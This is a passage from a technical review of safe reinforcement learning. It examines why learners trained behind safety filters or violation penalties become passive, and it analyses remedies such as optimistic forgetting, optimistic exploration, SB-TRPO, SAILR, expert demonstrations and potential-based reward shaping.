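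Their experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, navigation around obstacles, and the energy management of a building. As a remedy for a safeguarded environment, they subtracted from the reward an intervention penalty proportional to the size of the correction. For a safeguarded policy, they tested two remedies. One added a term to the training objective that pulls each proposal towards its corrected version, and the other trained a second critic to predict future corrections. The table gives average returns for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, with each remedy at its best setting. Higher returns are better.

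| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, safeguarding the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum. With a remedy, safeguarding the policy matched or beat the penalised alternative on all four tasks, but it took roughly 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 7 to 23 points on the quadrotor and navigation tasks, so small gaps in the table mean little.

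The best remedy depended on where the good actions lay. The extra term in the objective can move a proposal only to the edge of the safe region. This suits navigation, because the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. The second critic can move proposals further inside, and it did better on the other three tasks.

Safeguarding the environment also sometimes hurt performance. On the pendulum, A2C, an algorithm with a stochastic policy, averaged −177 without the extra term in its objective, and the filter corrected it about 170 times per attempt. Adding the term raised the average to about −7.

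All four tasks give a reward at every step, so these results show that aliasing can hurt a learner even when reward is not rare. The failure also differs from passivity, because the quadrotor controllers without a remedy relied on the filter almost constantly, with more than 190 corrections per attempt, but were not avoiding the task. Aliasing would probably contribute more to passivity if the filter replaced every unsafe reach with a stop and the reward came only at the end. The remedies would then pull the arm's proposals back towards safe movements but give it no information about where the goal is.

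Another approach is to learn only from the actions the robot executed. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) did this with teams of simulated robots in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They had found that a standard algorithm trained behind a filter collided in 98 per cent of attempts once the filter was removed. The filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe proposals, and the critic overvalued them. Their method does not use the critic's estimates for actions missing from the data, and it also trains the policy to copy the filter in artificial near-collision states. The resulting policies used only local observations and had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered test attempts. The reward again included progress towards the goal, so the experiment does not show whether the method would help when successes are rare.

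### Would the learner be stuck without the filter?

A learner can become passive without a safety filter or a safety penalty. Kumar and colleagues trained bidders in a simulated auction with no safety rule, where a bid had to exceed 5 to win and a bidder that never won earned zero. They started the bids at around 10 so that the learners would see rewards from the start. At one learning rate, all three runs of an algorithm with a critic improved substantially, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training. An update had pushed the bids below the winning threshold, so the learners hardly ever received a reward that could move the bids back up. Limiting the size of each update let REINFORCE keep a high reward in every run, but some runs with a critic still collapsed.

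Carr and colleagues saw something similar in Avoid, where a robot has to cross a grid without meeting patrols. It earns 1,000 for reaching the goal, and loses 1,000 if a patrol catches it and 1 for every step. Without a shield, the learner settled in a corner that the patrols could not reach and scored −100 per attempt, while the best policy would have scored 991. If every crossing ended in either 991 or roughly −1,000, the robot would have to succeed about 45 per cent of the time for crossing to score better than waiting. A shield would prevent capture, so a failed crossing would score the same −100 as staying in the corner. The robot would then have no reason to prefer the corner, but the shield would not guide it to the goal.

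A passive policy behind a filter is therefore weak evidence that the filter caused the passivity. To measure how much the filter contributes, the designer has to train the same learner on the same task without it, usually in simulation. The comparison should count only safe successes, because the unshielded rover in Refuel did better on short attempts partly by risking an empty battery. It should also keep any penalty for violations separate from the filter. Otherwise, removing the filter exposes the learner to losses like those in Avoid, and those losses may themselves make it passive.

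Researchers can first try a test that takes less compute, comparing how often a random policy succeeds with and without the filter. In Evade, the shield raised the success rate from about 1 to 8 per cent, so removing it would have made the reward even rarer.

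## The view that the safety signal teaches the learner to do nothing

A learner can give up on a task even when the filter leaves a route to the goal open and exploration sometimes finds the goal. The cause may be the safety signal itself, which can be a penalty on each intervention, a learned estimate of danger, or a weight on violations that grows during training. On this view, a passive learner has responded correctly to a signal that makes doing nothing look better than clumsy attempts. The most useful tests change the safety signal and keep the task and its reward the same.

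### When an attempt is worth its penalties

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a success pays 1. During the attempt the filter intervenes $k$ times on average, and each intervention costs $c$. Ignoring discounting, the attempt is worth $p - kc$. Standing still is worth 0, so trying is better only if

$$p > kc.$$

If each attempt triggers ten interventions, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention makes trying worthwhile only if the learner succeeds in more than one attempt in ten. A penalty of 0.1 would require a success rate above 100 per cent, so no attempt is worthwhile. The same comparison applies to a language model that loses points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

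Practice changes both $p$ and $k$. A beginner rarely succeeds and often runs into the filter, while a skilled policy usually succeeds and seldom needs correcting. The success rate that makes an attempt worthwhile therefore differs between them:

| Penalty per intervention | Ten interventions per attempt | Two interventions per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | above 1% | above 0.2% |
| 0.01 | above 10% | above 2% |
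| 0.1 | impossible | above 20% |

Suppose a beginner succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts and triggers ten interventions in each, while a skilled policy succeeds in 90 per cent and triggers two. With a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.01 per intervention, an attempt is worth −0.05 to the beginner and 0.88 to the skilled policy. The beginner breaks even at a penalty of 0.005 and the skilled policy at 0.45. At any penalty between those values, the task is worth learning, but the beginner earns more by standing still. A designer who tests the penalty on a competent controller will not notice the problem, because that controller earns a positive return throughout the range.

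The beginner might still improve before it gives up. Let $e$ be the probability that it attempts the task at all, so that its expected return is $J = e(p - kc)$. The three ways to change this return have the slopes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial e} = p - kc, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = e, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial k} = -ec.$$

While $p$ is below $kc$, the slope for $e$ is negative, so each update makes attempts rarer. As $e$ falls, the slopes that favour more successes and fewer interventions shrink in proportion. A learner that attempts the task one time in a hundred gets a hundredth of the gradient towards a better reach that it would get if it always tried. Whether it ends up skilled or passive depends on whether it improves faster than its attempts die out, so two training runs with the same penalty can end differently.

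### A penalty that did nothing until it did too much

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found an abrupt change of this kind in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated robot on Point-Button, where it must drive to the correct button among several while avoiding moving obstacles. Their filter brakes the robot to a stop whenever it cannot verify the next step of the movement. They tried penalties of several sizes, each subtracted whenever the filter intervened. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the filter intervened. At 0.1, the robot learned to avoid the filter above all else. They report that tuning such a penalty often gives either no reduction in interventions or a drastic loss of performance.

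The break-even condition illustrates how a tenfold change in the penalty can have this effect, but it does not model their task, Point-Button. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot gets a new target each time it reaches one, so no single success is worth 1. The standard version of the task also rewards the robot for moving closer to the button. The robot could also avoid the filter without standing still, by driving around in open space far from the obstacles.

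Thumm and colleagues then tried to make interventions rarer without penalizing the learner for them. Both of their methods check the learner's whole intended movement, followed by a stop, before the robot starts it. If the movement could trigger the brakes, proactive replacement draws random actions until one passes the check. Proactive projection keeps the intended direction but shortens the movement, searching for the longest part of the straight path that avoids everywhere the obstacles could reach. If the search finds no safe action, the robot executes a neutral one, such as not moving. The original filter stays active, so a poor replacement cannot cause a collision.

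For comparison, they trained a third learner that tried to keep total interventions under a limit. The algorithm adjusted the penalty for interventions automatically during training, so they did not have to choose a fixed one.

On four Safety Gym tasks, with ten training runs each, projection greatly reduced interventions. Its return was slightly lower than the plain filtered learner's but higher than that of the learner with the cost limit. Replacement helped less, because the random draws often failed to find an action that passed. Thumm and colleagues also trained a six-jointed arm to reach a target near a moving person. With only the standard filter, the arm performed well but triggered the brakes in 2.5 per cent of steps, and in up to 7.5 per cent early in training. Projection and replacement both cut the rate to about 0.25 per cent. Projection slightly reduced performance, while replacement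 did not. The learner with the cost limit never found a policy that both performed well and reduced interventions, even after an exhaustive search over its settings.

These methods reduce $k$ in the condition above. An episode of the arm task lasts up to 400 steps, so an intervention rate of 2.5 per cent means ten interventions in a full episode, and 0.25 per cent means one. If each intervention carried a penalty of 0.01, the success rate needed to make an attempt worthwhile would fall from 10 to 1 per cent. At the early intervention rate of 7.5 per cent, the learner would need to succeed 30 per cent of the time, which is hard to do at the start of training.

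### How failed attempts shrank a learned safe set

A learner can also become passive when its filter learns from the same failures. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, traced this in three simple navigation tasks. In Simple Point Bot, a robot steers around a block by choosing its velocity. In Bottleneck, it passes through a narrow pipe between two chambers without touching the walls. Simple Velocity Bot repeats the block task, but the robot controls only its acceleration and cannot observe its velocity. The reward is −1 for each step until the robot reaches the goal and 0 at the goal.

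The robot starts with recorded examples of two kinds, some that reach the goal and some that deliberately hit an obstacle. From these it learns to predict its own movements, the value of each state, where the goal is, and which states break a rule. It also learns what Quessy and colleagues call a safe set, though they use the term in a different sense. Their classifier is trained to satisfy

$$f(s_t) = \max\big(\mathbb{1}(s_t),\; 0.3\, f(s_{t+1})\big),$$

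where $\mathbb{1}(s_t)$ is 1 if the state belonged to a successful attempt and 0 otherwise. A state on a successful path scores 1, and a state one step away from such a path scores 0.3. The score thus measures whether the robot has succeeded from a state. It can be low in a place where nothing dangerous has ever happened.

At each step the robot plans five actions ahead. It looks for the plan with the best predicted value, but only among plans that probably avoid obstacles and are likely enough to end inside the learned safe set. After each attempt it adds the new data to its memory and retrains its predictions.

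With too few demonstrations, this loop runs backwards:

1. The initial policy is not robust enough and often misses the goal.
2. The failed attempts enter the memory as examples of states that did not lead to success.
3. Retraining lowers the value of those states and shrinks the learned safe set.
4. The planner rejects more and more movements because they would end outside the set.
5. The robot stays near its start, where it can no longer produce the successes that would enlarge the set again.

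After 50 updates on Simple Point Bot, the learned safe set was effectively empty. The robot predicted that every movement would be unsafe and stayed at its starting position.

More demonstrations give the robot more time to improve before its failures outweigh them. As a simplified example, suppose every attempt passes through the same starting state, and the classifier learns the share of those attempts that succeeded. After 50 failures, that share is one third with 25 successful demonstrations and 71 per cent with 125.

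In experiments by Quessy and colleagues, the robot earned no reward on the Simple Point Bot task with fewer than 125 demonstrations, or on Bottleneck with fewer than 50. On Simple Velocity Bot, it did not learn a reliable policy with any number they tried. They describe the failure as binary, meaning that the robot either learned the task or made no progress.

The remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the robot's last 25 attempts from memory whenever performance over them falls below a set minimum, which was half of the normalised return. This prevents those attempts from shrinking the safe set further. With this change, the learned safe set grew during training. Simple Point Bot learned from as few as 25 demonstrations, a fifth of the number it needed before, and Simple Velocity Bot learned to reach the goal with 125.

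This is good evidence for the proposed chain of causes, because the task, the reward and the demonstrations stayed the same and only the treatment of failures changed. The remedy still needs some demonstrations that reach the goal, since there would otherwise be no success to remember. It may also make the robot less safe, because a run of bad attempts can include collisions, and deleting the run removes what the robot could have learned from them. Quessy and colleagues compare the two versions by their returns, which do not show how many extra collisions the optimism might cause.

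The variety of the data mattered as well as its quantity. Quessy and colleagues compared 200 demonstrations from a hand-written controller with 200 from policies trained to behave in varied ways. The robot reached the goal sooner with the controller's data. After 50 further attempts, however, it had a larger safe set with the varied data, and it struggled to extend its exploration safely with the controller's data.

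### When the learner overestimates the risk

The robot in Simple Point Bot came to treat harmless states as unsafe. A learner that has no filter and only estimates the cost of its actions can make the same error. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in GuardedMaze, a small grid with two routes to a goal. The short route passes through a cell where a guard may be present. Crossing that cell costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it. The long route always costs 4, and the cost limit is 5.

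If the guard is present 15 per cent of the time, the short route has an average cost of 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, which is within the limit. A learner that uses only the average cost should take this route, and it did in all ten training runs. The other learner, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, uses the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of attempts. That figure is 20 for the short route, so the learner should take the long route, but it did so in only 60 per cent of its runs. When the guard was present 10 per cent of the time, the rate fell to 30 per cent. McCarthy and colleagues show an example in which the learner got stuck and took neither route, which they attribute to it overestimating the cost of the long route.

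The reward in GuardedMaze does not favour inaction. The learner loses 1 for each of its first 32 steps and gains 16 at the goal. If it never arrives, it scores −32, whereas reaching the goal in 28 steps scores −12. But the algorithm turns the cost limit into a penalty, and in effect maximises

$$\text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{estimated cost},$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight that it adjusts during training. Suppose $\lambda = 3$. With the correct cost of 4, the long route scores −12 − 12 = −24 and beats staying put, which costs nothing and scores −32. If the learner estimates the cost at 7, the long route scores −33 and staying put wins. These values are invented, but they show that a moderate error can reverse the choice even when the reward discourages idleness.

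The learner would correct an error like this if it took the long route a few times and saw the true cost, but the error makes it avoid the route. An overestimate that applied equally to every action, including staying put, would not change the learner's preference. But a passive learner collects most of its data near its starting point, so its estimates become accurate there and may stay too high elsewhere.

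McCarthy and colleagues break this circle with Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), which uses a separate policy for exploration. ORAC trains several networks to estimate the cost and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. For exploration in GuardedMaze, it uses the average estimate minus twice the standard deviation. If two networks estimate a route's cost at 5 and 9, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is 2, so the exploring policy uses a cost of 3. Because this is below the limit, ORAC also reduces the weight on cost. ORAC shifts its exploratory actions towards the uncertain route, and the data it gathers there correct the estimate. It applies the same optimism to uncertain rewards. The policy intended for use after training remains cautious.

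ORAC found the long route in all ten runs when the guard was present 15 per cent of the time, and in eight of ten at 10 per cent. Counting each failed run as 500,000 steps, it took an average of 230,000 steps at 15 per cent and 263,000 at 10 per cent, compared with 308,000 and 425,000 for the original algorithm. The comparison is fairly clean, but the maze is tiny, and McCarthy and colleagues had to add a small bonus in one corner to encourage the learner to explore the long route.

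On larger tasks with denser rewards, optimism made less difference. In a Safety-Gymnasium task where a robot drives to a target, ORAC earned 34.2 and the original algorithm 33.8 at one level of caution, a gap well within the variation between runs. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC improved the average return from −1,418 to −1,299, while costs rose slightly but stayed within the limit. ORAC does not guarantee safety during training. A filter could block dangerous exploration while the optimism counters the overestimate, but McCarthy and colleagues did not test that combination.

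### Early penalties with a lasting influence

Overestimates are most likely to form early in training, when nearly everything the learner tries goes wrong. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, connect this with primacy bias, the lasting influence of a learner's first experiences on what it learns later. They tested this on Island Navigation, a grid in which a learner has to cross an island without stepping into the water, which brings a penalty and ends the attempt. Only reaching the goal gives a reward. The learner sees an image of the whole grid, and each attempt uses one of four island layouts.

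They trained a deep Q-network, which estimates $Q(s,a)$ with a neural network. The learner explored at first but quickly stopped. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near its start until the 100-step time limit. Its value estimates were low for every cell, including those far from the water, because it had learned from the penalties that moving is dangerous but not which cells to avoid.

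A second learner had the same task and the same penalties, but also received the distance from its cell to the nearest water. It assigned low values to cells next to the water and high values to cells three steps away, explored more of the island, and converged to the best policy. So the penalty makes passivity inevitable when the learner cannot tell dangerous states from safe ones and spreads the penalty over all of them, but not in every case. The extra measurement may also have helped with navigation in other ways, but the first learner's uniformly low values fit this explanation well.

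Outside a toy grid, the learner isn't given this distance, so Mani and colleagues trained a network to estimate it from experience. For each state, the network estimates the probabilities of different numbers of steps remaining before a violation, and the learner receives this prediction as part of its observation. Because the network trains on attempts by many past policies, its estimate depends less on the current policy's skill.

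In a driving simulator, this addition raised the success rate of the constrained algorithm CPO from 9 to 47 per cent and reduced its total cost during training from 2,715 to 1,997. In a task with a robotic hand, CPO's return rose from 4,154 to 7,176 and its failures fell from 6,667 to 4,797. The improvement varied between algorithms and between the five runs of each. One of the four algorithms tested received less reward on a button-pressing task with the addition than without it. Still, several learners became more successful and safer, which suggests that their earlier caution was not necessary for safety.

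*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in safety critics, which are networks that estimate the future cost of an action. Designers often bias these critics towards overestimating cost so that they don't miss real dangers, but this can also flatten the differences between actions. A policy that follows the slope of the estimated cost then gets little information about which direction is safer. In a driving task with many hazards, a critic biased this way had an error of 1.95 in this slope, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary critic. The paper's own critic, which adds caution mainly where its estimates are uncertain and the predicted cost is above average, had an error of 0.10.

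A simulated arm received a reward of 3.9 on a reaching task with the new critic, compared with −1.5 with the conservative critic and 2.0 with the ordinary one, and its cost was lower than with the conservative critic. The results varied by task. On a task with buttons and many obstacles, the ordinary critic led to both the lowest reward and the lowest cost. On a running task, the new critic led to slightly less reward than the conservative one, but far less cost. A flattened cost estimate can stall learning, but the amount of deliberate bias is only one factor in how timid a policy becomes.

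### When the weight on violations can only rise

Many algorithms adjust the weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, after each round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar c - d)\big),$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cost of recent attempts, $d$ is the permitted cost, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. If violations are unacceptable, the designer may set $d$ to zero. As Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out, the multiplier can then only increase, because the cost can never be negative.

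Suppose a new learner incurs an average cost of 20 for its first 50 updates, with $\eta = 0.01$. If the limit is zero, the multiplier grows from 0 to 10 and stays there, even if the policy commits no more violations. With a limit of 5, it would reach 7.5 and return to zero after 150 violation-free updates. In a task with a reward of 1 for success, the multiplier of 10 left by the early violations acts as a large fixed penalty on later ones. A learner that succeeds half the time would then score higher by standing still unless it committed fewer than one violation in twenty attempts.

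Algorithms without a multiplier can get stuck too. CPO looks for the best reward among nearby policies that satisfy the limit. If there are none, it ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which the learner chooses whether to enter a second state. In that state, one action earns a reward safely and the other causes a violation. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. But a learner that still sometimes picks the harmful action can reduce its cost by entering less often, and they prove that CPO never raises its probability of entering above the initial value. If it starts by entering 20 per cent of the time, it can earn at most 20 per cent of the available reward.

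Wagner and colleagues' algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only part of the fastest possible cost reduction (75 per cent in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to improve the reward. In the example, the learner can then learn the safe action instead of only staying away. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost.

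Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of zero and 20 million training steps. On the harder version of the task in which a point robot drives to a target, CPO completed 86 per cent of its episodes without a violation but had an average return of −1.5. The reward measures progress towards the target, so a stationary robot would have scored about zero, and CPO's robot probably moved away from the target. SB-TRPO had an average return of 2.4, but only 68 per cent of its episodes were free of violations. Raising the older algorithms' cost limit from 0 to 15 increased rewards on the harder tasks only modestly and clearly reduced safety.

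A designer who regards any collision as a catastrophe could not accept either result. SB-TRPO avoided useless behaviour partly by taking risks that CPO did not, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard when deploying such a policy. A limit of zero does not always produce passivity, however. CPO committed no violations and earned as much reward as SB-TRPO on a task where a hopping robot must stay below a set speed.

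### The case for penalising interventions

Penalties may carry these risks, but without them the learner has little incentive to become safe itself, which is the main objection to relying on the filter alone. The filter may not be available after training, for instance because its predictions need too much computing power. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) argue that training with a penalty can produce a policy that is safe without the filter, and that the penalty need not be large.

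SAILR compares each proposed action with what a backup policy would do. If the proposed action is more dangerous than the backup's by more than a set margin, the backup takes over. The learner's attempt ends there with a penalty, and the learner gets no reward for what the backup does afterwards. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on these shortened attempts.

The argument depends on the filter allowing at least one action wherever it blocks another. Wagener and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the best policy for the penalised problem never triggers an intervention, however small the penalty. If no allowed action exists, it may be worthwhile for a policy to collect reward on the way to an unavoidable intervention and accept the penalty. That policy would commit the violation if the filter were removed.

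They also prove bounds for policies that are only nearly optimal. Let $R$ be the size of the penalty and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best return in the penalised problem. Then

$$\text{loss of return} \le \Big(R + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big) P + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{added risk} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{R}.$$

The lost return is measured against any comparison policy the designer chooses, and $P$ is the probability that this policy would trigger an intervention. The added risk is how much the probability of a violation rises when the designer removes the filter. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction equals 100, so raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 hardly changes the bound on lost return. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the same change reduces the bound on added risk from 0.5 to 0.05. In theory, then, a larger penalty makes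 the learner much safer with little loss of performance.

Wagener and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, which earns a reward for forward speed and must keep part of its body within a range of heights. One filter planned 16 steps ahead with a model of the robot. A simpler one checked only whether the predicted height at the next step was within a somewhat narrower range. The researchers varied the penalty for each filter, then measured the finished policies without any filter. In every case, larger penalties reduced the return and made the policy safer. Larger penalties also made the learner safe sooner in training.

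With the 16-step filter, any penalty above zero was enough for the policy to learn to be safe. The simple filter needed a relatively large penalty, probably because it sometimes intervened when no acceptable action remained. In the main experiments, where the penalty was 0.1, the simple filter prevented every violation during training, but the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe without it. The designer can therefore keep the penalty small by using a filter that intervenes while an acceptable action remains, although each run with the 16-step filter took 24 hours on a 64-core server.

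The gradual decline in this sweep contrasts with the sudden change that Thumm and colleagues saw on Point-Button. Both tasks reward progress, so sparse reward does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that SAILR ends the attempt at the first intervention. The learner can then incur at most one penalty per attempt, so $k$ never exceeds 1 in the break-even condition. On Point-Button, the robot could incur penalties repeatedly over 1,000 steps. Another possible reason is that the half-cheetah earns reward from its first stride, before any intervention can end the attempt.

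A handover robot gets no such early reward because its only reward comes at the end, so even a small penalty per attempt can make standing still the better choice before it has learned the task. The bounds of Wagener and colleagues still hold for this robot, but they include $\varepsilon$, its shortfall from the best policy. If the best policy earns 0.6 and the robot stands still, $\varepsilon$ is 0.6, and the performance guarantee allows exactly that loss.

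## Do demonstrations and shaped rewards restore competence?

The designer of a passive robot can keep the safety filter unchanged and add demonstrations of the task or small rewards along the way. If the robot is passive because rewards are rare, this should work even though the filter still blocks the same movements.

### Expert help behind a shield

Thumm and colleagues gave learners this kind of help in *Human-Robot Gym*. They trained a simulated arm on six tasks near a moving person: reaching a point, picking up and placing an object, lifting an object with the person, handing the person an object, taking one from the person, and stacking objects with the person. Reaching and lifting had dense rewards. The other four tasks had sparse rewards, which were delayed in both handovers and in stacking. The shield was on throughout and allowed slow contact only in the handovers.

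For each task they wrote an expert by hand, a controller that steers the gripper towards its next target using a few rules of thumb. Adding noise to its actions produced a varied set of recorded trajectories. They then compared four learners, training each five times per task:

- Plain soft actor-critic had no expert help.
- The second learner began each attempt in a state taken from the expert's trajectories.
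- The state-imitation learner also began in expert states, and earned extra reward for staying close to an expert trajectory.
- The action-imitation learner earned extra reward for choosing actions close to the expert's.

Expert starts help because they put success within a few steps. The filtered random walker reaches position 10 within 20 steps in 7 per cent of attempts from position 1, but in 82 per cent from position 9. Once a learner can finish from position 9, reaching that position has value, so the learner can learn to move there from position 8, and so on back to the start.

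The two imitation rewards at step $k$ are

$$r_{\text{state}} = (1-w)\,r + w\,2^{-\kappa \lVert s_k - \tilde s_k\rVert}, \qquad r_{\text{action}} = (1-w)\,r + w\,2^{-\kappa \lVert a_k - \tilde a_k\rVert},$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\tilde s_k$ and $\tilde a_k$ are the expert's state and action, and $w$ is a small weight. A perfect match earns a bonus of $w$, and the bonus halves with every $1/\kappa$ of distance. If the expert would move the gripper by $1/\kappa$, an arm that copies the movement earns $w$ and an arm that stays still earns $w/2$. Moving therefore pays better than resting from the first step, long before the first success.

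Expert knowledge helped on the sparse-reward tasks, where imitating actions worked at least as well as imitating states. On pick and place, the action-imitation learner succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time and outperformed the expert. The state-imitation learner did not do significantly better than the learner with expert starts alone, so the starts probably account for most of its gain. Expert knowledge did not improve performance on the two dense-reward tasks. Thumm and colleagues suggest that the imitation rewards added little there because they resembled the dense reward.

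No learner solved stacking or the handover from person to robot. Rare reward is unlikely to be the only reason, because the learners made some progress on the handover from robot to person, which has the same kind of sparse, delayed reward and the same type of shield. The researchers rated the two handovers as differing only in manipulation, which is harder when the robot has to take the object.

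These results are consistent with the view that rare reward causes passivity, but they do not isolate its effect. The study did not test any task with both a sparse and a dense reward, so other differences between the tasks may explain why expert help mattered only in some. Every learner also trained with the shield, so the study cannot show how much the shield slowed learning or whether expert help made up for it.

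The action-imitation reward requires an expert policy that the designer can query at every training step, and no such policy exists for many manipulation tasks. Expert starts require only recordings of an expert, but the designer must be able to put the robot and its surroundings into a state partway through the task. This is easy in a simulator but slow on a real robot.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

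A designer without an expert can reward progress directly, but the learner may then collect the bonuses instead of finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

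$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Suppose the designer sets the potential to zero in every state that ends an attempt. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the learner did on the way. In an attempt that never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero and the total is the same. Shaping thus changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best.

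Suppose a robot is three steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The potentials along the way are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the potential at the goal is 0.

| Step | Task reward | Shaping bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Third | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.20 |
| Discounted sum | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

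The return is 0.81 with or without shaping, but the robot now receives some of it at every step. If it steps forward and then back, it gains 0.36 and then loses 0.4. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.36, so the robot gains nothing from the detour.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies in every environment and that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other bonus that depends only on the transition does so.

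The same sum limits what shaping can do about passivity. A failed attempt and an endless wait both receive $-\Phi(s_0)$ in total, so if intervention penalties make a clumsy attempt worth less than standing still, it is still worth less after shaping. Shaping can only help the learner become skilled sooner, before it stops trying. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one whose initial estimates of $Q(s,a)$ include the potentials. So with a good potential, the learner can tell after one step whether it has reached a more promising state, without waiting for its first success.

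### Bonuses that lead the learner astray

The classic example of a badly chosen bonus comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Rewarded for progress towards the goal, the program learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly. The three-step example shows why. If each step forward earns 0.4 and a step back carries no penalty, going straight to the goal is worth about 1.89, while stepping forward and back forever is worth about 2.11.

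Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared potential-based shaping with a bonus for getting closer to the goal that carried no deduction for moving away. They tested both in two small gridworlds where the learner sees only the cells near it. In one, a line of lava with a single gap separates the start from the goal. In the other, the barrier is a wall. They used the same learning algorithm throughout and changed only the reward. In 20 runs with the bonus, no learner mastered the task.

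Shaping of the correct form did not always help either. In the lava world, a potential based on the shortest path through the gap sped up learning, but one based on straight-line distance did no better than the sparse reward alone and caused more than twice as many deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials were negative during an attempt and zero at its end, so stepping into lava, which ended the attempt, raised the potential sharply. Halfway to the goal, that step earned a bonus of about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step in the right direction. Dying is never the best policy because it forfeits the task reward, but a learner early in training encounters the bonus first. A safety filter would block the step, so shaping may be safer with a filter than without one.

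Negative potentials also reward a robot for standing still. If the potential is −1 at the start and $\gamma = 0.99$, a stationary robot receives $0.99 \times (-1) - (-1) = 0.01$ at every step. Before discounting, this bonus adds up to 3.24 over a 324-step attempt, but only about 0.1 over a successful 20-step attempt. With discounting, the advantage almost disappears, as the theorem requires. But many algorithms learn from rewards over short stretches of steps, so the bonus might still hinder learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw some learners with the smallest field of view get stuck in loops in the world with the wall. To test whether the bonus explained the loops, they added 1 to every potential, which turns the bonus into a penalty. Some learners still got stuck, so the bonus cannot be the only cause.

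The imitation rewards in *Human-Robot Gym* also lack the protective form, which is a good reason to keep their weight small. Suppose the expert completes a handover after 50 steps, the handover ends the attempt, and standing still earns half the imitation reward at every step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and an imitation weight of $w = 0.01$, copying the expert is worth about 0.99 and standing still for a very long time about 0.5. With $w = 0.1$, copying the expert is worth 4.5 and standing still 5, so the arm would earn more by standing still.

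A designer can also have a language model write the bonuses. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on grid tasks in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, with ten training runs per task. In one task, the learner had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It succeeded in 2.3 per cent of attempts with the sparse reward alone, and in 97.6 per cent with bonuses that the language model had revised after short trial runs. On an easier task, crossing a gap in a lava barrier, the success rate was 64 per cent with the sparse reward alone, 38 per cent with bonuses written in one go and 54 per cent with revised bonuses, although results varied widely between runs. One common fault was "reward flooding", in which the learner collects many bonuses without completing the task. The researchers' automatic check detects this from a high shaped return combined with a low success rate. A designer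 can measure both on any robot whose successes are easy to count.

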